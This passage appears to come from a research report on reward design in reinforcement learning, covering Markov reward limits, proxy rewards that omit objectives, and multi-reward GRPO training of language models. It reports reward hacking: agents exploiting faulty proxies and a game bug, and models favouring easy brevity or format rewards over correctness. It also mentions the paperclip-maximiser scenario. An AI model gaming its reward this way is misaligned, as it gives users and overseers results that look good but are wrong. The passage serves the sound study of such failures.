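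Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each relevant policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to look for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above all others. It runs in polynomial time but needs a complete model of the environment. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were chosen at random, like the rewards in Karwowski and colleagues' work, these proportions are little guide to how often such failures occur in practice, but they show that the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

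They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, a designer who doesn't know which homes a robot will work in may be unable to write a correct reward for it, even if one exists for each home.

### When the only candidate is a weighted sum

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suppose the designer has a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each of several objectives, and ask when a single Markov reward produces the same ranking. They prove that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the objectives also produces that ranking. A designer who has ruled out every weighted sum has therefore ruled out every Markov reward.

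A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, as explained in the section on tracking an objective. Two policies with the same score on every objective must tie under the designer's rule, so the reward must give them the same value. This means the value depends only on the objectives' scores. Because those scores are also linear in the visit counts, the value must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

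Skalse and Abate compare this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group whose members each maximise expected utility. If the group also maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The housemates' designer does not maximise expected utility in this sense, so Harsanyi's conclusion does not apply.

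The table gives four rules that a designer might reasonably want, with the special cases in which a Markov reward can express them.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first objective, with each later one used only to break ties | No two objectives genuinely differ, apart from being exact opposites or unaffected by the policy |
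| Worst objective | By the lowest score on any objective | One objective has the lowest score under every policy |
| Number of targets | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | No choice of policy affects whether any threshold is met |
| Constraint | By the second objective, once the first reaches a threshold | The two objectives rank policies identically, or the threshold does not separate policies |

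In each special case, the rule is redundant. For example, if Ana gets less help than Ben whatever the robot does, prioritizing the worse-served housemate is the same as prioritizing Ana.

These results are strict because they require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the designer only needs the desired policy to be optimal, Skalse and Abate note that some Markov reward achieves this for any deterministic, stationary policy. For example, the designer could give the robot 1 for each action that the desired policy would take and 0 for any other. But this requires knowing the desired policy in advance, and it ranks the other policies by how closely they imitate it, which may have little to do with how good they are.

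Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test by arguing that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the sub-optimal ones that training might produce. The same reasoning motivates the monotonic relation. Still, a small ranking error may do little harm, and they leave open how much a designer can lose by using a scalar reward as an approximation. In the housemates example the loss is large, because any unequal weights reduce the worse-served housemate's average from a possible 5 to 0.

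They find a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Suppose a designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Maximizing the expected square root of the return would express this preference, since √5 is about 2.2 and half of √11 is about 1.7. However, no Markov reward gives a return equal to the square root of the original return on every conceivable trajectory. For discount factors of at least 0.5, a new Markov reward can only rescale the original return or add a constant to it, and neither affects the choice.

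One exception is an environment where the final state reveals everything that led up to it, such as one shaped like a branching tree. The designer can then give a reward at the end equal to any function of the return, such as the lower of two scores. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the same reward may produce different behaviour in another environment.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

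These limits are central to a dispute about how far a scalar reward can take artificial intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them and some social skill to stop other squirrels from stealing them. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned a wide range of skills in the board game Go from a reward for winning and a penalty for losing.

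Silver and colleagues' claim is about the abilities an agent will acquire by pursuing almost any goal in a rich enough environment. They warn against confusing it with the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can express. Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward maximisation may drive intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number.

"Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, claims that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-averse utilities. Vamplew and colleagues reply that linear weights cannot reach some solutions and that a strict order of priority has no scalar equivalent. They are right about weighted sums, but the original claim is broader. In the framework of "Reward is enough", what the environment does next can depend on the whole history, so the reward can too. The designer can therefore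 give a nonlinear utility as the reward at the end of an episode, and the theorems about Markov rewards do not rule this out. However, no reward for individual episodes can express the utility of the average outcome across episodes.

Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a specialised case, and argue that solutions to specialised problems usually do not generalise. Vamplew and colleagues respond that scalar rewards are the special case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They are formally right, but a problem with a fixed utility for each episode can also be rewritten with a scalar reward and a larger state. A designer cannot tell from generality alone which version is easier to learn or to specify.

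**Whether intelligence needs several objectives.** Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward can account for learning and imitation. They doubt that it can account for social intelligence or for the full range of human language use, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also note that animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and that the value the brain places on food changes with hunger.

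Silver and colleagues already allow for something like this when they say that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal it serves. Vamplew and colleagues describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, and producing animals with many objectives. They respond that an artificial agent would have to modify its own structure to develop many objectives in this way, and that designers can more easily supply the separate rewards themselves. In making this practical argument for vector rewards, they concede that a single objective could be enough in principle.

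An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn policies for many utility functions at once and switch between them as soon as people's priorities change. An agent that receives only the combined number has to learn again under the new reward, although it may keep its knowledge of how the environment works. None of the constructions that turn a vector problem into a scalar one preserve this advantage of vector rewards. The advantage is limited to objectives already in the vector; if people come to value something that nobody measured, both agents have to start learning about it.

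Silver and colleagues suggest that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence. They imagine an agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, or build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The resemblance does not refute the hypothesis, since an agent can be both intelligent and dangerous, but it is a reason not to build intelligent agents by giving them a single simple reward.

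Their alternative is to add separate rewards for safety, law and social norms, and have people review the resulting trade-offs. A commenter on the forum post asked what this adds beyond splitting the reward into several channels. Vamplew and colleagues answered that a scalar reward covering every relevant factor is very hard to specify, and that an agent may be unable to learn the best trade-off from it. They cited their own work on avoiding side effects, where single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune than multi-objective ones on some problems. This supports the claim about tuning, but it doesn't show that designers who write several rewards are less likely to leave out something important. A pebble collector with a safety reward could still cause any harm that the reward's definition omits.

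### Learning with a nonlinear utility

An agent can still learn a goal that no scalar reward expresses if its algorithm works with the separate objectives. Skalse and Abate outline a method for utilities that are smooth functions of the average scores. The agent calculates how a small change to its policy would affect each average, uses the utility function to combine these effects, and moves the policy in the direction that raises utility fastest.

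At any moment, this is the same as following a weighted sum whose weights change with the scores. Suppose the robot currently averages (7, 3), and its utility is a smoothed version of the lower score. Almost all the weight is then on Ben's score, so the robot shifts its time towards him. As the averages approach (5, 5), the weights become equal and the robot stops shifting. With fixed equal weights, moving away from (7, 3) would not have improved the total, because every mixture of the two extremes has the same sum.

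A utility that applies to each episode requires memory instead. Suppose a visitor does three units of chores for either Ana or Ben, chosen at random, and the robot then has time to do three units for one of them. The robot should help the housemate the visitor didn't, so that both end up with 3. If it cannot remember whom the visitor helped, it will help the same person half the time and leave the other with 0. The lower of the two scores then averages 1.5, however the robot chooses. Vamplew and colleagues therefore say that the agent's state must include the rewards it has accumulated so far on each objective.

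A policy that depends on accumulated rewards needs continued measurements of every objective for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary policy can run without a reward signal once it has finished learning. If the only way to measure Ben's score is to ask him, the robot has to keep asking after training ends. A faulty measurement also affects the robot's behaviour at once, without further training.

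Chance events create a different difficulty when utility depends on average outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues write that explicitly multi-objective methods can directly optimise any measure of utility, but separate rewards alone do not ensure this. Suppose half of all days are dusty, and the owner wants as much cleaning as possible while the charge left averages at least 2.

| Day | Thorough cleaning | Light cleaning |
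|---|---|---|
| Dusty | Cleaning 10, charge 0 | Cleaning 2, charge 4 |
| Clear | Cleaning 3, charge 0 | Cleaning 2, charge 4 |

The best plan is to clean thoroughly on dusty days and lightly on clear ones, which averages 6 for cleaning and exactly 2 for charge. But a robot that picks one action each day and checks the requirement against that day's expected charge will always clean lightly. It averages 2 for cleaning and leaves twice as much charge as the owner asked for.

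The robot's policy is still suboptimal even though its objectives and utility function are right and its predictions are accurate. Thorough cleaning on a dusty day is acceptable only because of what the robot does on clear days, so the algorithm has to evaluate the policy as a whole. If there are other agents in the environment, the result also depends on their policies, which is covered in the section on several objectives and several agents.

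## What changes as the number of objectives grows

The number of terms in a reward function can differ from the number of things the designer cares about. If a chess program earns a small reward for each capture and a large one for winning, its reward function has two terms but one objective. A delivery robot's reward function has one term if the robot is rewarded only for each parcel it delivers, even if its owner also cares about safety, noise and battery life.

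Adding a term can make a proxy safer. In the three-room house with equally valuable rooms, the proxy [1, 0, 0] counts only the attic and is hackable. Adding a term for the bedroom gives [1, 1, 0], which is safe. Adding a term for the kitchen keeps the proxy safe if its weight is between 0 and 2. But with a weight of 3, the proxy ranks cleaning only the kitchen above cleaning both other rooms, so it is hackable again.

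The claim that reward design gets harder with more objectives is therefore about how many things the designer cares about and how accurately the reward terms represent them. A designer with more objectives must find more terms and set more weights. We can use the cleaning robot example to calculate how much error in those terms and weights the designer can tolerate.

### A house with more rooms

The following calculation, which is original to this report, extends Skalse and colleagues' robot example to n rooms, each worth 1, so the true reward is the number of rooms cleaned. The robot can clean any combination of rooms. The calculation covers only deterministic policies, because the theorem on unhackability already rules out almost every proxy when random policies are allowed. Three rooms gave 28 pairs of policies to compare, but nine give 130,816, so it is easier to look for the pairs that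 a proxy is most likely to rank in the wrong order.

Suppose the true reward is the number of rooms cleaned, and the proxy counts some rooms correctly but leaves out the rest. If it leaves out only one room, a policy that cleans more rooms than another loses at most 1 point, so the proxy never ranks it lower. If it leaves out two, a policy that cleans only those two rooms scores 0, while a policy that cleans a single counted room scores 1. The designer can therefore safely leave out only one room, however many the house has, which is a third of the rooms in a three-room house but only 1% in a hundred-room house.

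Now suppose the proxy has a term for every room, but each weight may be too high or too low by a fraction e. Rooms that both policies clean add the same amount to both scores, so we can ignore them. The hardest comparison is between a policy that cleans k + 1 underweighted rooms and one that cleans k overweighted rooms. The proxy avoids reversing them when

(k + 1)(1 − e) ≥ k(1 + e), or equivalently e ≤ 1/(2k + 1).

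The limit is tightest when k is as large as possible. Together, the two policies clean 2k + 1 different rooms. This number is odd, so it is at most n when n is odd and n − 1 when n is even. The largest safe error is therefore 1/n for odd n and 1/(n − 1) for even n above 2.

| Rooms | Possible policies | Rooms the proxy can leave out | Largest safe error in every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 33% |
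| 9 | 512 | 1 | 11% |
| 101 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1 | 1% |

These limits assume the worst possible combination of errors, but random errors are not much safer. Suppose each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −e and e. With so many policies, one of them cleans the k + 1 rooms with the lowest weights, and another cleans the k rooms with the highest. For odd n, their average proxy scores are equal when e is 2/(n − 1), which is 25% for nine rooms and 2% for 101. For big houses, this tolerance is about twice the worst-case limit, but it still shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rooms.

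A proxy's correlation with the true reward is a poor guide to whether it is hackable. A proxy that leaves out two of 100 rooms is hackable even though its linear correlation with the true reward over all policies is 0.99. The safe proxy that leaves out one of three rooms has a correlation of only 0.82.

Equal room values make this an easy case in one respect, because policies with different true rewards differ by at least the value of one room. If one room were worth 1 and another 1.01, errors of 1% could reverse their order. The model is pessimistic in other respects, because the designer knows only the maximum size of the errors, and a single reversal counts as failure even if it never affects the final policy.

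The limit on the possible loss does not depend on the number of rooms. The chosen policy's proxy reward is at most 1 + e times its true reward, and the best available policy's proxy reward is at least 1 − e times its true reward. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore gets at least (1 − e)/(1 + e) of the best available true reward, which is 82% when the errors are 10%. In a house with 101 rooms, errors of 10% are ten times too large to guarantee the right order, but the owner still loses at most 18% of the reward.

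This protection depends on every term being positive. Suppose a policy brings benefits worth 9 and does damage worth 10, for a true reward of −1. If the proxy overstates the benefits by 10% and understates the damage by 10%, it scores the policy at +0.9, and the robot will prefer the policy to doing nothing. The protection also disappears when the proxy has no term for an objective, because the formula gives no guarantee for an error of 100%.

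### Objectives with no term

In the house, a robot that ignores a room gains nothing by making it dirtier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by contrast study cases where neglecting one objective frees resources for the others. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which the designer wants to increase. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be together, and each attribute has a minimum. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

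If the robot's optimization of the proxy converges, every attribute missing from the proxy provably ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards. This result requires only that the proxy be continuous and always increase with the attributes it includes.

An attribute at its minimum is not necessarily a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The designer might have given it up willingly. Their main theorem identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Two conditions together guarantee it:

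- If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Technically, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

The compactness condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns are one way to meet it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from increasing it slightly, divided by the extra resources this takes. Suppose utility and resource use are both sums with one term per attribute, and increasing an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit. The condition then holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and approaches zero.

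Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, the designers eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

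Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other attributes at 6, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All attributes equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

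The proxy is useful for much of the process. At the start, the designers do want more revenue and engagement, and the system reaches the best possible state on the way. The system then goes past that state because nothing in the proxy distinguishes it from later states. The loss is limited here because the attributes can't fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute missing from the proxy that can become arbitrarily bad.

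The theorem does not depend on the number of attributes, and it can apply even when the proxy leaves out one of only two. The number matters if the designers can measure only a few. With the same resource limit and a proxy that covers two attributes, the robot ends with 71% of the best possible utility when there are four attributes in total, 35% when there are 16, and 14% when there are 100. If the designers can always measure half of the attributes, the figure stays at 71%. In this example, the result depends on the share of objectives that the proxy covers, and that share falls if people value more things than they can measure.

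In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, the robot holds constant every attribute missing from the proxy. The designers can then choose a proxy whose gains exactly equal gains in utility, but the robot has to preserve a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

The other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a robot that may destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In that worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers a missing attribute only when this helps raise the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small changes by such a robot are guaranteed to increase utility. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities until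 all four attributes reach 5, and the designers should stop at that point.

Combining the remedies reaches the best state. At each interval, the designers put only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the rest constant. The proxy therefore needs only two terms at a time, however many objectives there are. But the designers must still compare all the objectives regularly to choose those two.

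### Experiments with wrong weights and missing objectives

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic set of experiments that gives some indication of which errors matter in practice. The researchers built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents on each proxy. The environments were a highway with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

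| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Different measure | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Limited area | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Wrong weight | No |
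| COVID | Ignores political cost | Different measure | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards surviving with few shots instead of points | Different measure | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of financial cost | Different measure | Yes |

By this count, five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking, including only one of the four with wrong weights but four of the five with other faults. This fits the calculation above, in which the loss is limited when a weight is moderately wrong but not when a term is missing. However, nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a general pattern, and the harm from a wrong weight depends on how wrong it is.

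The count may also understate the danger from wrong weights. Pan and colleagues mostly tested whether the true reward fell as they made the agent's neural network larger. When they instead trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy with the wrong weight, the true reward rose and then fell, although their summary lists this proxy as harmless.

Their main finding is that more capable agents often did worse. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In the traffic task that rewards average speed, self-driving cars controlled by small networks merged onto the highway, and only those controlled by larger networks blocked the on-ramp. Giving agents finer control over acceleration, or more accurate information about COVID infections, also lowered the true reward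 while the proxy stayed about the same. In four of the five hacked cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, so results from smaller agents were of little use for predicting the change.

An agent can exploit a missing objective, as happened when the COVID proxy reward left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions early, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the network scored well on the health and economic terms. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may not accept restrictions without a visible reason.

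The insulin case is more debatable. The larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it avoided. Pan and colleagues define the true reward from the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A patient who can afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's policy, which Pan and colleagues classify as misaligned.

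In Riverraid, the proxy that rewarded survival with few shots worked as intended for most agents. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some agents instead found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

Pan and colleagues show that a proxy reward can cover most of what the designer wants, and correlate strongly with it, yet still fail. They measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent and found that it was positive in most of the hacked cases. They did not vary the number of objectives, so their experiments do not directly test whether hacking becomes more common as objectives are added.

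Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later tested their penalty on visit counts in the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments, and it kept agents from doing worse than the base policy. The designer doesn't need to identify the missing objective to use this penalty, so it works much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to limit the robot's effects.

### Learning many objectives that are already specified

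Other research is more encouraging about large numbers of objectives. Most of it starts with correct objectives and examines how hard it is to learn good policies for them, so it addresses failures to learn more than errors in the reward.

#### How much data an agent needs

The most favourable theoretical result comes from Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*. The agent knows m reward functions but not how the environment behaves. It can ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state. After collecting its data, it must be able to produce a nearly optimal policy for every weighted average of the rewards, without asking the simulator anything more. Wang proves that the number of questions needed in the worst case is roughly

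(S × A × H³ / ε²) × min{S, 1 + ln m}.

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, ε is the permitted loss in value, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps the agent looks ahead. The formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew in proportion to the number of objectives, m. Going from 10 to 1,000 objectives multiplies Wang's bound by at most about 2.4, and the bound stops growing once 1 + ln m reaches S.

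Adding objectives takes little extra data here because they all share one environment. The agent can use the same data about where its actions lead for every objective. Similar weights also lead to similar optimal values, so the agent does not need separate data for each set of weights.

The result assumes that the designer has given the agent the exact reward for every state and action, so it leaves out the work of specifying the objectives. It also covers only weighted averages, which exclude compromises such as dividing the evening between the two housemates. Wang does not analyse computing time.

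The meaning of ε also changes as objectives are added, because the weights must sum to 1. With 100 equally weighted objectives, a policy can fall short by as much as 100ε on one of them and still be within ε of the best average. Ruling out a shortfall larger than ε on any single objective this way would require an average accuracy of ε/100. Because the number of samples needed scales with 1/ε², that would take about 10,000 times as many samples. The logarithmic growth in samples therefore applies to a designer who cares about the average, and may be misleading for one who needs every objective to do well.

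#### Performance with up to 20 objectives

Adding objectives need not harm learning, according to experiments with a simulated city planner. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent divides resources such as water and labour among competing demands. The agent receives the user's weights on the objectives as an input, so a single policy can serve many users. Performance stayed fairly stable as the number of objectives increased from 5 to 20, provided that the network was large enough and trained for long enough.

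They used deliberately simple objectives for this test. Each one depended on its own product and always increased with the amount produced. Calculating the ideal policies for 20 objectives would have taken too much computation, so they judged the agent by the share of available resources it used. Every ideal policy uses all the resources, but a policy can also use them all on the wrong objective.

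A separate ordering score partly fills this gap. It measures whether the agent produces more of something when the user gives that thing more weight, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect order. With 20 objectives, the agent scored 0.89, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.78. The agent usually followed the user's priorities, but the score does not measure whether it produced the right amounts.

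The rest of the benchmark suggests that the shape of the objectives can matter more than their number. Jiang and colleagues compared four learning methods by hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats. A ratio of 1 means the agent's policies cover as much volume as the ideal set.

| Problem | Objectives | Best average hypervolume ratio |
|---|---|---|
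| Smooth objectives | 2 | 1.00 |
| Objectives with sharp thresholds | 2 | 0.28 |
| Sparse rewards, problem 3a | 5 | 0.81 |
| Sparse rewards, problem 3b | 5 | 0.30 |
| Varied links between resources and demands | 5 | 0.99 |

One of the two-objective problems was thus about as hard as the hardest five-objective problem. Objectives with thresholds are difficult because an agent may spend resources on a product without making enough of it to earn any reward. On the hardest problems, results varied widely between the five training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

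A method with high coverage can also produce unreliable policies. On the five-objective problem with varied links, the method with a ratio of 0.99 produced results that looked Pareto-optimal for only 22% of the weightings tested. For the other 78%, another of the agent's own policies dominated the result. A user who asks for one policy could therefore get a poor one even though the whole set looks excellent.

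#### Combining correlated objectives

Many real objectives rise and fall together, which may make large numbers of them easier to handle. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most benchmarks in the field have only two to four objectives. They built a traffic-light task with sixteen objectives, one for the waiting time in each incoming lane of a junction, and had the agent learn to compress these into four rewards.

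Each compressed reward is a weighted average of all sixteen original ones, and every weight is positive. A policy that is optimal for some positive weighting of the compressed rewards is therefore Pareto-optimal for the original ones. If another policy improved one lane's waiting time without worsening any other lane's, it would score higher on all four compressed rewards, so the first policy could not have been optimal. When Park and Sung removed the requirement that weights be positive, the hypervolume in their experiment fell to zero.

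With compression, the hypervolume was 37.9 times as large as when the same algorithm learned from all sixteen rewards directly. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because lengthening every side of a sixteen-dimensional box by only about 26% would increase its volume by the same factor. In a moon-landing task with five objectives, compression to three increased the hypervolume by a factor of 8.3, equivalent to lengthening each side of a five-dimensional box by about 53%.

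The poor results without compression support the claim that more objectives make learning harder, at least for the algorithm tested. The improvement with compression suggests that the difficulty depends less on how many objectives there are than on how many can vary independently. But compression limits the user to mixtures of the four learned averages, which rules out some priorities among the sixteen lanes.

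Correlation between objectives can also make weights easier to set. Suppose the robot's house has sixteen equally valuable rooms, four on each floor, and the robot always cleans a whole floor at a time. It then chooses among four floors instead of sixteen rooms, and the largest safe error rises from 1/15, or 7%, to 1/3, or 33%. If a more capable robot learns to clean rooms separately, the objectives are no longer correlated in this way and the largest safe error returns to 7%.

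#### Conflicts between terms during training

Even with the right objectives and weights, reward terms can interfere with one another as the agent learns. A learning algorithm calculates the reward's gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters increases the reward fastest. Each term has its own gradient, and the usual method adds them. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step along one then lowers the reward from the other.

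Suppose a walking robot's reward for speed has the gradient (3, 0), and its penalty for energy use has the gradient (−2, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), so most of the progress on speed disappears. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, GCR-PPO, that removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority gradient. It gives terms for the task itself priority over terms that encourage smooth or efficient movement, so the energy gradient becomes (0, 1) and the sum becomes (3, 1). When two terms have equal priority, it removes the conflicting part from both gradients.

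GCR-PPO earned more reward than PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, in ten of 13 simulated robot tasks. The average gain across all 13 was 4.6%, but most of that came from two tasks with humanoid robots, where the gains were 19% and 34%. The other eleven averaged about 0.6%. The gain tended to be larger in tasks with more conflicting pairs of reward terms, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

Munn and colleagues then added as many as four objectives, such as a long stride or low energy use, to a running task and as many as six to a throwing task. Some combinations were impossible to satisfy. GCR-PPO improved the reward by an average of 80% in running but only 2.6% in throwing. As they added objectives, standard PPO increasingly settled on policies that pursued one objective at the expense of the rest.

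The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of objectives, since ten objectives form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. But tasks with the same number of objectives can differ greatly in how much those objectives conflict, so Munn and colleagues measure conflicts directly instead of counting objectives. Resolving the conflicts lengthened training by up to 54%.

The method also needs a correct order of priority. When Munn and colleagues gave all terms equal priority, the average gain in running fell to 30.5%, and the robot did 65% worse at throwing than with standard PPO. The designer therefore still has to decide which objectives matter most, even after conflicts are removed. Removing conflicts also makes the agent better at earning its reward, and in Pan and colleagues' experiments this kind of improvement often made a faulty proxy harmful.

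## How a sum of rewards can favour the easiest objective

A reward function can fail even when every objective has a sensible reward term. This happens when developers train language models, where they often combine a reward for correct answers with auxiliary rewards for format, brevity or speed. They usually add the rewards and train the model on the total. If one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model may learn to earn that one and neglect the rest.

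### How GRPO scores a group of answers

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm it builds on, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. The reward function scores each answer. If there are several rewards, the score is their sum.
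3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths question, and each answer gets three rewards of 0 or 1, one each for being correct, properly formatted and short.

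| Answer | Correct | Formatted | Short | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Training therefore makes answer C more likely, even though it is wrong. Answer A is the only correct one, but its advantage is zero, the same as answer B's.

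Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this loss of information "profile aliasing" in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Different reward profiles, such as [1,0,0] and [0,1,0], add up to the same number. This is harmless if the designer values the two profiles equally, but it causes trouble here because a correct answer matters more than a tidy one.

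Dividing by the standard deviation loses more information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that, with two answers and two rewards, the advantages are the same whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. The division can also cancel the designer's weights. Suppose none of the four answers is correct, only one is short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The scores are then 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if brevity had a weight of 1.

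### A model with one hard reward and one easy one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a simplified version of the problem with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1. The agent can attempt the task, take a shortcut that always earns the auxiliary reward, or do something useless that earns neither. Two numbers describe the task:

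- The compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. It is the same for attempts and shortcuts.
- The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that an attempt earns the primary reward when it does not earn both.

The table shows the outcomes when η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9.

| Outcome | Attempt | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Primary reward only | 81% | 0% |
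| Auxiliary reward only | 0% | 90% |
| Neither | 9% | 0% |
| Average sum of rewards | 1.01 | 1.10 |

An attempt earns the primary reward 91% of the time and a shortcut only 10% of the time. The shortcut still has the higher total because it always earns at least one reward, while 9% of attempts earn nothing. In general, the shortcut's lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)],

where f is the rule that combines the rewards, and the numbers in brackets are the primary and auxiliary rewards. With a simple sum, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The lead is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, so even an attempt that succeeds 99% of the time has a lower average total than the shortcut.

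The main theorem in "Multi-Reward Hacking" applies to any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same score if the two rewards are swapped, as long as it gives a higher score for one reward than for none and never a lower score when a response earns an extra reward. Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO the probability of the shortcut then tends to 1, even if the agent starts out strongly favouring attempts. The proof uses the average update at each step and ignores random variation between groups.

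If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, always attempting the task is worth 0.83 and always taking the shortcut is worth 0.19. Li and colleagues calculated a run in which the agent started with a 45% chance of attempting the task, a 5% chance of taking the shortcut and a 50% chance of doing something useless. With these weights, the true reward started at about 0.38 and rose as the agent stopped choosing the useless action. The shortcut then took over in about 10,000 updates, and the true reward fell towards 0.19.

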